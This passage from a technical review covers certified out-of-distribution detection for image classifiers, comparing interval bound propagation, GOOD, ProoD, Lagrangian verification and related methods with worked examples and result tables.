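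Methods based on linear relaxation keep some of that information. As *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes, the verifier CROWN places each ReLU between two straight lines and traces the resulting expressions back to the input. In the example, $h_1$ lies below the line $0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.1$, while $h_2$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ because its ReLU never cuts anything off. Substituting both gives

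$$f_1 - f_2 \;\le\; (x_1 - x_2 + 0.2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5) \;=\; 0.7 - 2x_2 \;\le\; -0.1 .$$

This is the exact answer. The two $x_1$ terms cancel, which they could not do once IBP had replaced the units with ranges.

In the example the slack affects only the less likely class, but in a deep network it builds up from layer to layer. The width of a unit's range before the ReLU is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute weights into each unit sum to 5, each layer can widen the ranges fivefold. A starting width of 0.02 can then grow to more than 300 after six layers, which makes the confidence bound practically 100%.

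### Training with the bound

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that IBP gave no useful guarantees for networks trained normally, with outlier exposure or with ACET. The average upper bound on confidence was 100.0% on every OOD dataset. Their method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), therefore includes the bound in the training loss. This favours weights that keep the ranges narrow around outliers. For example, a ReLU unit whose input has an upper limit below zero outputs zero throughout the ball and adds no width.

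GOOD does not minimise the confidence bound directly, because it caused numerical problems early in training. It uses the largest of all the limits, $D(z;\varepsilon) = \max_{k,l} D_{kl}$, which also bounds the confidence, since

$$\max_{z' \in B(z)} \log \mathrm{Conf}(z') \;\le\; D(z;\varepsilon) - \log K .$$

With ten classes, this simpler bound exceeds 100% confidence once $D$ is greater than 2.3, so it is useless as a certificate for most images. It still works as a training target, because both bounds are lowest when all the logits are equal throughout the ball.

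Even $D$ is difficult to minimise. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN it can start several orders of magnitude above the classification loss, which is only about 2.3 for a network that guesses among ten classes. Adding the two together would leave the network with almost no reason to learn the classes. The loss for an outlier is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CUB}}(z;\varepsilon) = \log\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}D(z;\varepsilon)^2 + 1\Big).$$

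The logarithm reduces a $D$ of 1,000 to a loss of 13.1, and a $D$ of 10 to 3.9. For small $D$, the loss is close to $D^2/2$, so it behaves like squared error near the end of training. The full objective adds this loss, weighted by $\kappa$, to the usual classification loss on ID images.

Damping alone did not make training stable. When the researchers added the full outlier loss at once, the network assigned equal probability to every class for all images, including ID ones, and never recovered. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they therefore started from a network trained with CEDA, a close relative of outlier exposure that penalises the logarithm of the confidence. They then raised $\varepsilon$ from near zero to its final value over about 200 passes through the training data, and $\kappa$ over about 300. The whole run took 900 passes, compared with 420 for ordinary training and outlier exposure.

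### Outliers that resemble ID images

GOOD's training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, including the leftover pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. If one of these pictures shows a dog, the network can lower its confidence bound on it only by becoming less confident about dogs in general.

The quantile version of GOOD avoids forcing a bound on such images. It ranks the images in each batch of 128 outliers by $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CUB}}(z;\varepsilon)$. GOOD-80 applies this loss to the 80% with the lowest values, or 102 images. For the other 26, it uses $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CUB}}(z;0)$, which penalises high confidence at the image itself but not around it. GOOD-100 applies the bound to every outlier and GOOD-0 to none, which makes GOOD-0 another method similar to outlier exposure.

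The ranking uses only the network's current bounds, not labels, so it exempts any outlier that is hard to certify, whether the image shows a real dog or just has features the network handles badly. With SVHN as the ID data, for instance, the exempted images tended to contain fewer objects.

These are the results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.01:

| Training | Accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
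|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD-40 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 38.2% | 24.8% |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD-95 | 90.4% | 80.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD-80 the best compromise. It is about as accurate as outlier exposure and provably more robust, since its guaranteed AUC is well above outlier exposure's adversarial AUC. But that guaranteed AUC is only about 42% to 48%, which is no better than giving every image the same score. It exceeds 50% only for the highest quantiles, where the AUC on unaltered images falls below that of ordinary training.

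GOOD-80 gives CIFAR-10 images an average confidence of 64.1%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. Its average confidence on unaltered CIFAR-100 images is only 23.1%, but the average proven upper bound is 64.4%. The certificates therefore don't rule out a typical attacked OOD image scoring about as high as a typical ID image. The guarantee for the chimpanzee photograph, a confidence below 22.7%, is much stronger than this average bound.

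ACET has the best adversarial AUC in the table by a wide margin, but it has no guarantee. The version that Meinke and colleagues retrained was far less robust. GOOD also lost less robustness at radii larger than those used in training. At 0.03, three times the training radius, ACET's adversarial AUC falls to 34.5%, while GOOD-80 has an adversarial AUC of 36.0% and a guaranteed AUC of 32.6%.

### House numbers, digits and letters

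The guarantees are much stronger when the ID data looks unlike ordinary photographs, so that few training outliers resemble it. GOOD-100 works best in these cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a radius of 0.03 for SVHN and 0.3 for MNIST:

| ID data | OOD data | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| SVHN | Photographs of classrooms | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
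| SVHN | Smooth noise | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST | EMNIST letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

On SVHN, the guarantee does not reduce accuracy. GOOD-100 classifies 96.3% of house numbers correctly, slightly more than the same network with ordinary training. The proven upper bound on its confidence averages 14.5% for CIFAR-10 photographs, far below its average confidence of 91.5% on house numbers. The main exception is smooth noise, made by blurring random pixels. The researchers suggest that house-number images are similarly smooth.

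The result for letters is the opposite. GOOD-100 separates unaltered letters from digits better than any other method in the comparison, even though its training outliers were general web images, not letters. Its confidence averages 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, compared with 87.9% on letters for outlier exposure. But the proven upper bound on its confidence averages 99.2% for letters, so the certificates rule out almost no level of confidence.

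Some of that may be unavoidable, because some letters look like digits and a change of up to 0.3 per pixel can alter a pen stroke considerably. The attacks found high-confidence images around many letters, but the ranges may also be much too wide. Excluding the hardest outliers from the bound doesn't help much, as the best guaranteed AUC for letters at any quantile is 5.6%.

The gap between the guaranteed and adversarial AUC can also be wide on photographs. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD on CIFAR-10 with outliers from OpenImages. Against SVHN, GOOD-80 had a guaranteed AUC of 43.4% and an adversarial AUC of 76.8%. They think the attack is partly responsible, because maximising GOOD's confidence means pushing up an essentially random class. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GOOD-100 presents the attacker with the same difficulty and its AUCs are 34.9% and 36.3%. The ranges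 are probably wider around images like those that GOOD-80 leaves out of the bound during training.

### Verifying a network after training

If a method with tighter bounds could certify an ordinary network, GOOD's special training would be unnecessary. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) tried this on networks trained without regard for verification. Their method uses Lagrangian duality, which the small example can illustrate.

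Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ stand for the values of the two hidden units before the ReLU. IBP allows them to take any values in their ranges, regardless of $x_1$ and $x_2$. The Lagrangian method also allows this, but adds a term for each mismatch:

$$2\max(0,a_1) - \max(0,a_2) + \lambda_1 (x_1 - x_2 - a_1) + \lambda_2 (x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 - a_2).$$

For values that a real input can produce, both brackets are zero and the expression equals $f_1 - f_2$. Its maximum over all allowed values is therefore an upper bound on the true maximum for any $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. Setting both multipliers to zero gives 0.1, the same as IBP. Setting $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = -1$ gives $-0.1$, the exact answer. In a large network, an optimiser searches for good multipliers, and stopping it early can loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

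Berrada and colleagues extend this to networks with random weights, which average their predictions over many draws of the weights. They replace the multipliers with functions, although their main OOD tests use only linear functions. They also solve the softmax step exactly by checking every combination of logit positions, where each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten classes give $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations, which computers can check in parallel within milliseconds. A hundred classes would give about $5 \times 10^{47}$, so this step is impractical with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

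Each test compared the method with a standard form of bound propagation on 500 OOD images. One network was Bayesian, with a probability distribution for each weight. The others used dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each evaluation.

| Task and network | Radius | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, Lagrangian | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST against letters, small Bayesian network | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
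| The same | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| MNIST against letters, dropout network | 0.01 | 0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| The same | 0.05 | 0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, largest dropout network | 0.001 | 0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The Lagrangian method is clearly better in every row, and it produces guarantees for the dropout networks, where bound propagation produced none. But the radii are very small. A radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so an attacker who had to save the altered image as an 8-bit file couldn't change it at all. GOOD-80 guarantees more on the same pair of datasets, 42.3%, at ten times the radius. Verifying the largest network also took about seven minutes per image on an ordinary processor.

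The adversarial figures for the Bayesian network call for some caution because the AUC rises from 86.9% to 88.8% as the radius grows from 0.01 to 0.05. A larger ball contains every point of a smaller one, so the true worst-case AUC can't rise with the radius. The attack must have missed some effective perturbations at the larger radius, and the true worst-case AUC may be much closer to the guarantee than the reported figures are.

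In another test, Berrada and colleagues assumed a weaker opponent: random noise that changes each pixel independently by at most 0.04, with an average change of zero. Their certificate bounds the expected confidence for every noise distribution of this kind. On an MNIST network, it guaranteed an AUC of 23.2%, compared with 5.4% for a method that used only the limits on each pixel. The bound can be tighter because independent changes mostly cancel out, but it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses all the pixel changes together. The network in this test was trained with CEDA, although Meinke and colleagues describe the work as verifying ACET models.

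Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees still depend heavily on the ranges computed for the intermediate layers. If those ranges are very wide, better multipliers can recover only part of the loss.

### Depth, stability and the number of classes

GOOD's accuracy is close to ordinary training's only when both use GOOD's architecture, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers for CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues reached 95.0% with ordinary training on an 18-layer residual network, about five points more than GOOD-80. Their own retrained GOOD-80 model reached 87.4%. They say GOOD is restricted to shallow networks because the slack in IBP becomes too large in deeper ones.

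The network is shallow but takes up 135 megabytes, more than a standard 50-layer residual network. Almost all of this is in the first fully connected layer, which links 65,536 values to 512 units.

On CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues ran the original GOOD code with the CIFAR-10 settings and obtained only models with an accuracy below 25%, compared with 77% for ordinary training. The number of classes is a likely reason, because the GOOD loss depends on the largest bound on any logit difference, and 100 classes have 9,900 such differences instead of 90. GOOD might still work on CIFAR-100 with other settings, since this kind of training is sensitive to its settings and they didn't report tuning them for the new dataset.

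Research on certified classifiers has since produced several possible remedies. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that IBP still gives the best results in certified training, despite its loose bounds. Better initial weights, extra regularisation and normalisation layers (absent from GOOD's networks) have shortened the period in which $\varepsilon$ has to rise gradually.

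Newer methods also relax the bound during training. SABR uses PGD to find an adversarial point, then applies IBP to a small box around it instead of the whole ball. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss at an attacked image and the loss from the IBP bound. Relaxing the bound this way for outliers would offer an alternative to GOOD's quantiles, since it would ease the requirement on every outlier instead of dropping it for some. The final certificate would still have to cover the whole ball.

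Kaulen and colleagues also found that many published configurations were poorly tuned and that recent methods improve on older ones by less than originally reported. Their tests measure whether a classifier keeps the correct label around ID images, so they don't show how much these techniques would improve a bound on confidence around OOD images.

Verification after training has also advanced. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) tightens bounds for $l_2$ perturbations and handles networks with more than two million parameters, but GOOD's CIFAR-10 network has about 35 million and needs $l_\infty$ bounds. No work from 2024 to 2026 appears to have applied such tighter bounds, or the newer forms of IBP training, to OOD detection. Stoica and colleagues' recent detector uses noisy copies of the input instead. Meinke and colleagues kept IBP but avoided comparing every pair of classes by certifying a separate network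 that only distinguishes ID from OOD inputs.

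## Adding a certified discriminator to an ordinary classifier

GOOD uses one network both to classify inputs and to detect out-of-distribution ones. Classification works best with a deep network, but interval bounds are useful only for a shallow one. ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, uses two networks. An ordinary classifier picks the class, while a small discriminator estimates the probability that the input is in-distribution. Only the discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can be any depth.

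### Mixing the two outputs

Let $p_k(x)$ be the classifier's probability for class $k$ and $q(x)$ the discriminator's output, a number between 0 and 1. Meinke and colleagues combine them by considering two cases. If the input is ID, the classifier's probabilities apply. If it is OOD, they assume that it carries no information about the classes, so every class gets $1/K$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

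$$\hat{p}_k(x) = q(x)\,p_k(x) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}.$$

The score is the largest of these $K$ probabilities. When $q(x)=1$, the combined model returns the classifier's own prediction, and when $q(x)=0$, it gives every class probability $1/K$, however confident the classifier is. For any value in between, the formula shrinks all the classifier's probabilities by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so their order doesn't change. The combined model therefore predicts the same class as the classifier alone and has the same accuracy.

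Suppose an attacker has altered the chimpanzee photograph so that the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.99. If the discriminator outputs 0.14, the combined confidence is only $0.14 \times 0.99 + 0.86 \times 0.1 \approx 0.22$.

The attacker can try to raise both outputs at once. But no probability can exceed 1, so the combined confidence is at most $q + (1-q)/K$, which increases with $q$. Over the whole perturbation ball $B$,

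$$\max_{z \in B} \mathrm{Conf}(z) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\max_{z \in B} q(z).$$

The bound does not depend on the classifier, so it holds for a classifier of any depth, even if the attacker could set the classifier's output at will. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is needed only for the discriminator. With ten classes, if the discriminator's output is proven to be at most 0.14, the confidence is at most $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.14 \approx 0.23$, about the level that GOOD guaranteed for the chimpanzee photograph.

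On unaltered OOD images, the combined score is low mainly because outlier exposure has trained the classifier to give them low confidence. The score stays low even where the discriminator's output is too high. The discriminator matters when an attack has raised the classifier's confidence.

### Training the discriminator

The discriminator comes first. Its last layer produces a single number $g(x)$, the log-odds that the input is ID, so $q(x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. For an outlier $z$, IBP supplies an upper limit $\bar{g}(z)$ on the log-odds over the whole ball of radius 0.01. With $N$ ID images $x_r$ and $M$ outliers $z_s$, training minimises

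$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-g(x_r)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\log\big(1+e^{\bar{g}(z_s)}\big).$$

An outlier with a proven limit of 0.50 on $q$ contributes 0.69 to the second term, and one with a limit of 0.14 contributes 0.15. The first term uses the ordinary output at each ID image, without a ball around it, so the training isn't designed to protect ID images against perturbation.

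Unlike in GOOD, each outlier needs only one bound, however many classes there are. Training is also much more stable. As in GOOD, the radius and the weight of the outlier term rise gradually, here over the first 300 of 1,000 passes through the data. Meinke and colleagues report that 100 passes would have been enough for CIFAR, with slightly weaker results.

The CIFAR discriminator has three convolutional and two fully connected layers and takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for GOOD's network. Meinke and colleagues compared ten discriminator architectures with five to eight layers and found no relation between size and guaranteed AUC. They also force all the weights in the last layer to be negative, which gives a separate guarantee for inputs far from the training data, with no visible downside.

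### The bias shift

The loss gives ID images and worst-case outliers equal weight, as if half of all inputs were OOD. The discriminator's output therefore tends to be low even for ID images, and the mixture then caps their confidence too. With $q = 0.5$, a dog photograph can't score above 0.55, however good the classifier is.

Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to the log-odds after training the discriminator. This multiplies the odds by $e^{\Delta}$, or about twenty for $\Delta = 3$. At $q=0.5$, it raises the discriminator's output to 0.95 and the cap on confidence for the dog to 0.96.

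It also raises the limit for the chimpanzee. A discriminator bound of 0.14 corresponds to odds of 0.163. Multiplying by 20.1 gives odds of 3.27, or a probability of 0.77, and the confidence limit rises from 0.23 to 0.79. The certificate is still valid, but the detector could now be fairly confident that the chimpanzee is a dog without exceeding the limit.

A made-up example shows how the shift affects the AUC. The discriminator outputs 0.50 for one dog photograph, 0.05 for a second, unusual one, and 0.20 for the chimpanzee. Its output is proven to be at most 0.30 anywhere in the ball around the chimpanzee photograph. The classifier's confidence is 0.90 for both dogs and 0.40 for the chimpanzee.

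| | Confidence, Δ = 0 | Confidence, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First dog | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Second dog | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Chimpanzee, unaltered | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Chimpanzee, proven upper bound | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Without the shift, the second dog scores below the unaltered chimpanzee because of the discriminator's error, so the AUC is 50%. The shift raises the AUC to 100% by giving the classifier more influence. But the guaranteed AUC falls from 50% to 0%, because the bound for the chimpanzee is now above both dogs' scores. The shift moves the discriminator's outputs for the first dog and the attacked chimpanzee so close together, to 0.95 and 0.90, that the classifier's less than full confidence on the dog reverses their order.

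The shift can be interpreted as a change in how common OOD inputs are assumed to be. If the discriminator were perfect, adding $\Delta = 3$ would change the assumed share of OOD inputs from half to about one in 21, and adding $\Delta = 5$ would change it to about one in 149. In practice, Meinke and colleagues chose the shift by experiment. They tested each whole number from 0 to 6 on images from the training out-distribution. Among the shifts that beat outlier exposure's AUC there, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUC. If none did, they chose the one with the highest AUC. This rule puts performance on unaltered images first, so someone more worried about attacks might reasonably choose a smaller shift.

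The shift $\Delta$ can't be a trained weight. Increasing $\Delta$ raises the confidence on ID images, which lowers the classification loss, so training would keep increasing it until the guarantee was gone.

### Training the classifier, or keeping an old one

Meinke and colleagues train the classifier last, with the discriminator and its shift fixed. They apply the outlier exposure loss to the combined probabilities $\hat{p}_k$ instead of the classifier's own, weighting ID images and outliers equally. Only the classifier's weights change, so this step cannot weaken the discriminator's certificate. Training both networks together would also be awkward, because certified training needs a much longer and more gradual schedule than training an ordinary classifier does.

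The mixture formula also works with an existing classifier. In a version called ProoD-S, Meinke and colleagues trained a classifier with outlier exposure in the usual way and attached the discriminator afterwards. ProoD-S necessarily has the same accuracy as the outlier exposure classifier, and its AUCs on unaltered images are almost the same.

The guarantees are somewhat weaker than with two-stage training. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 is 44.7% instead of 46.1%. The drop is larger on Restricted ImageNet, with 50.1% instead of 57.5% against photographs of flowers and 40.8% instead of 52.7% against smooth noise. If both versions use the same discriminator and shift, their bounds for OOD images are the same, so the difference must come from their confidence on ID images.

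A company with a classifier already in service may well prefer losing a few points of guaranteed AUC to retraining. ProoD-S also lets the company change $\Delta$ at any time, whereas the two-stage version needs a new classifier for each value of $\Delta$.

### Results on three datasets

Meinke and colleagues tested ProoD with an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR and a 50-layer one on Restricted ImageNet. For CIFAR, the training outliers were OpenImages photographs. For Restricted ImageNet, they were the ImageNet photographs outside its nine animal classes. Meinke and colleagues attacked ProoD with the same gradient and black-box searches they used on ATOM and ACET, perturbing only the OOD images, within a radius of 0.01. The last column gives the guaranteed AUC when the discriminator's output alone is the score.

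| ID data | OOD data | AUC | Guaranteed AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC, discriminator alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Δ = 3) | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.1% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| | SVHN | 98.3% | 53.3% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| | Photographs of classrooms | 100.0% | 58.3% | 59.7% | 71.5% |
| | Smooth noise | 99.9% | 38.2% | 38.8% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (Δ = 5) | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.3% | 17.4% | 52.1% |
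| | SVHN | 91.5% | 19.7% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
| | Photographs of classrooms | 100.0% | 22.5% | 23.1% | 66.9% |
| | Smooth noise | 98.9% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 26.4% |
| Restricted ImageNet (Δ = 4) | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 76.8% |
| | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| | Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| | Smooth noise | 98.6% | 52.7% | 53.5% | 74.0% |

The classifier with the certified discriminator has an accuracy of 94.99% on CIFAR-10, 77.16% on CIFAR-100 and 97.25% on Restricted ImageNet. Outlier exposure reaches 94.91%, 77.25% and 97.10%, so certification causes practically no loss of accuracy.

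Meinke and colleagues believe the Restricted ImageNet results are the first worst-case OOD guarantees on high-resolution photographs. They are also the best results in the table, even though a larger image gives an attacker more values to change. This is probably because aircraft and cars are easy to tell from animals. Flowers are harder, partly because many of the insect photographs in Restricted ImageNet also contain flowers.

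A guaranteed AUC of 46.1% is weak protection. Together with the adversarial AUC of 46.8%, it means that attacked CIFAR-100 images score at least as high as CIFAR-10 images in about 53% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. The guarantee rules out the near-total reversal that attacks cause in outlier exposure, but when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, the worst case is close to a reversal. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the certificates rule out almost no attacks on any of the three datasets.

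The comparison with the retrained GOOD models on CIFAR-10 is mixed. GOOD-80 has a guaranteed AUC of 47.1% against CIFAR-100, one point above ProoD's, and 43.4% against SVHN, ten points below. Meinke and colleagues describe ProoD's guarantees as comparable to GOOD's or slightly worse, but this understates the gap on the other two datasets. GOOD-80 guarantees 70.6% against classrooms and 72.9% against smooth noise, compared with 58.3% and 38.2% for ProoD. ProoD performs better on unaltered data, where GOOD-80's accuracy is 87.4% and its AUC against CIFAR-100 is 76.7%, thirteen points below ProoD's.

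ProoD also provides guarantees even at a radius of 8/255, about three times the one used in training. At that radius, its guaranteed AUC is 39.2% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 46.9% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and 42.8% for Restricted ImageNet against flowers.

### Where the guarantee is lost

The guaranteed and adversarial AUCs in the table are never more than 1.4 percentage points apart, so a tighter proof could raise the guarantee by at most that much. Slower verification methods would therefore help ProoD little, and a larger improvement in its guarantee would require different networks.

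The last column of the table shows how much the combination loses. An ID image $x$ with discriminator output $q(x)$ has a combined confidence of at most $1/K + (1-1/K)\,q(x)$, while the bound for an OOD image is $1/K + (1-1/K)$ times the discriminator's proven limit. The ID image's confidence can exceed that bound only if $q(x)$ is above the limit. ProoD's guaranteed AUC can therefore never exceed that of the discriminator alone, and would equal it only if the classifier gave every ID image a confidence of 1.

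Real classifiers aren't fully confident on ID images, and this lowers the guaranteed AUC more when the shift is larger, because the shift squeezes the discriminator's outputs together. For example, a shift of 5 turns outputs of 0.5 for an ID image and 0.2 for the OOD bound into 0.99 and 0.97. If the classifier's confidence on the ID image is 0.95, the image then scores below the OOD bound. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 falls from 57.1% to 46.1%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, where the classifier gets almost a quarter of the images wrong and the shift is 5, it falls from 52.1% to 17.3%.

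The discriminator alone would avoid this loss but would be a poor detector. Its AUC on unaltered images is only 62.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its AUC against smooth noise is 29.6%, so it usually scores the noise higher than the photographs.

The main exception is uniform noise, where the guaranteed AUC for CIFAR-10 is 35.0% and the adversarial AUC is 94.7%. The discriminator's own guaranteed and adversarial AUCs on this noise are both 46.7%, so the gap must come from replacing the classifier's probability with 1 in the bound. The attacks rarely made the classifier confident on uniform noise, and a classifier with plain outlier exposure also keeps an adversarial AUC of 98.2%. Even if the classifier is hard to fool there, the guarantee can't reflect it, because the bound doesn't use the classifier's output.

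### How free is "almost for free"?

The title of Meinke and colleagues' paper on ProoD describes its guarantees as "(Almost) for Free". Bitterwolf and colleagues had made a similar claim for GOOD, but it held only for GOOD's own shallow architecture. ProoD's claim is much stronger because its accuracy matches that of a standard residual network.

Adding the discriminator sometimes makes ordinary OOD detection slightly worse. With OpenImages outliers, ProoD's AUC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is 89.8%, compared with 91.1% for outlier exposure and 90.0% for ordinary training. Against SVHN, ProoD's AUC is one point higher than outlier exposure's. Meinke and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times with the older Tiny Images outliers. The AUCs against CIFAR-100 averaged 96.0% for ProoD and 96.1% for outlier exposure, a negligible difference given the standard deviation of 0.1 points.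 They did not repeat the OpenImages runs, so it is unclear whether the 1.3-point gap is real.

Training time is a larger drawback. On CIFAR, the discriminator takes about 16 hours to train on one graphics card, while the classifier takes a little over four. Trying seven shifts means training seven classifiers, which adds about 30 hours. Stopping the discriminator's training after 100 passes would save most of the 16 hours, and using ProoD-S would avoid training the classifier repeatedly. On Restricted ImageNet, the discriminator takes 44 hours. That is still manageable, whereas Meinke and colleagues considered ATOM and ACET too computationally demanding to train at that resolution. Running the finished system requires modest resources, because the discriminator uses less than a third as much memory as the classifier.

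ProoD also does not protect the predicted class. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) attacked CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 2/255, and ProoD's accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 2.7%, about the same as for outlier exposure.

The discriminator may also add a weakness. An attacker who pushes the discriminator's output towards zero for a dog photograph can reduce the confidence to about 10%, however sure the classifier is, and the detector will then reject the photograph.

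### The choice of outliers

Both of ProoD's networks need example outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey from 2024, raises the general objection that such a collection is hard to assemble and unlikely to cover everything a detector might meet. Meinke and colleagues trained ProoD on two collections, which tests how much the choice matters. Earlier work had used 80 Million Tiny Images, but the dataset's creators withdrew it over offensive class labels, so the main experiments use OpenImages. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the shift is 3 for both collections.

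| OOD data | AUC, Tiny Images | AUC, OpenImages | Guaranteed AUC, Tiny Images | Guaranteed AUC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 96.0% | 89.8% | 41.9% | 46.1% |
| SVHN | 99.5% | 98.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 99.6% | 100.0% | 47.6% | 58.3% |
| Smooth noise | 99.7% | 99.9% | 55.8% | 38.2% |

Switching the training outliers to OpenImages lowers ProoD's AUC against CIFAR-100 by six points, which leaves it no better than ordinary training on that test. Outlier exposure also loses five points, so the drop comes from the change of outliers, not from the certificate. The older outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and CIFAR-100 is a labelled subset of the same collection. The 96% therefore probably overstates how well these detectors would handle near OOD images from elsewhere.

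ProoD's guarantees improve on all three sets of photographs, although the discriminator does not. Its guaranteed AUC drops from 61.0% to 57.1% against CIFAR-100 and hardly changes against SVHN and classrooms. The improvement must therefore come from higher confidence on CIFAR-10 images. A plausible cause is that Tiny Images still contains some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and training on them makes the classifier less confident about those classes. On smooth noise, however, the discriminator's guaranteed AUC falls from 71.5% to 49.7%, and ProoD's guarantee falls too.

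With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the selection rule gave a shift of 1 when the training outliers came from Tiny Images and 5 when they came from OpenImages. ProoD's guaranteed AUC against SVHN fell from 33.9% to 19.7%. The outliers therefore affect the size of the guarantee both through what the networks learn and through the shift that the rule gives.

Training on more varied outliers might not improve the guarantee much. On held-out OpenImages photographs, the kind of outlier it was trained on, the CIFAR-10 discriminator has an AUC of 64.8% and a guaranteed AUC of 59.0%, barely above its guaranteed 57.1% against CIFAR-100. A network with useful interval bounds struggles to separate even familiar outliers from CIFAR-10, and this limits the discriminator more than unfamiliar test images do.

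### Independent tests and later work

Franco and colleagues tested the released ProoD models, whose accuracies match those of the Tiny Images versions, and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. For CIFAR-10, they measured an AUC of 98.7%, a guaranteed AUC of 59.6% and an adversarial AUC of 64.2%. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 90.9%, 37.7% and 43.8%. These guarantees are higher than most of those Meinke and colleagues reported, but the averages include two kinds of random noise and several other far OOD datasets.

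When retrained with only 50,000 OpenImages photographs as outliers, ProoD reached an accuracy of 95.2%, an AUC of 96.9% and a guaranteed AUC of 63.4% on CIFAR-10, so the method seems to work without a huge set of outliers. Outlier exposure, retrained on the same images, had a slightly higher AUC of 97.4% but a lower adversarial AUC of 38.0%, compared with ProoD's 64.6%.

Parts of this retraining experiment need checking. For ATOM, Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUC of 97.6% and an adversarial AUC of 62.8%, which is impossible if both refer to the same model, images and radius. For ProoD on CIFAR-100, the released and retrained models have guaranteed AUCs of 37.67% and 37.68%. This is surprisingly close for networks trained on different outliers, and may mean that the same discriminator was used in both. The results for the released models don't have these problems.

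Franco and colleagues criticise ProoD for its low guarantees, its dependence on outside data and the poor scaling of IBP to larger models, but their own detector, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's discriminator and adds a denoiser in front of the classifier. No work from 2024 to 2026 appears to have improved the certified discriminator. Stoica and colleagues' 2026 detector attaches to a trained classifier, as ProoD-S does, and needs no outliers or extra training, but it gives no proven bound.

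A different kind of certificate describes the whole set of inputs that a network accepts. INVPROP (Kotha et al., 2023) computes a region guaranteed to contain every accepted input, so anything outside it is a certified outlier. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) adds an inner region in which the network provably accepts every input. This would supply the guarantee that ProoD lacks on the ID side, since an attacker would have to move an input out of the inner region to get it rejected.

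The demonstration uses a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and an extra output for outliers. Its inputs are points in a square, with two clusters of ID points and outliers spread over the rest. The new tool, PREMAP2, took 6.9 seconds to find an inner region with about 0.9 times the area of the true accepted set, and 2.9 seconds to find an outer region with about 1.1 times that area. But computing such a close fit may be very hard for photographs, because a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions and these inputs have two.

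## Certificates from random noise

The interval bounds behind GOOD and ProoD are useful only for shallow networks, because the intervals widen at every layer. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so depth doesn't matter. It replaces a score with its average over many noisy copies of the input. Two nearby images have almost the same collection of noisy copies, so their average scores must be close, however erratically the network scores the individual copies.

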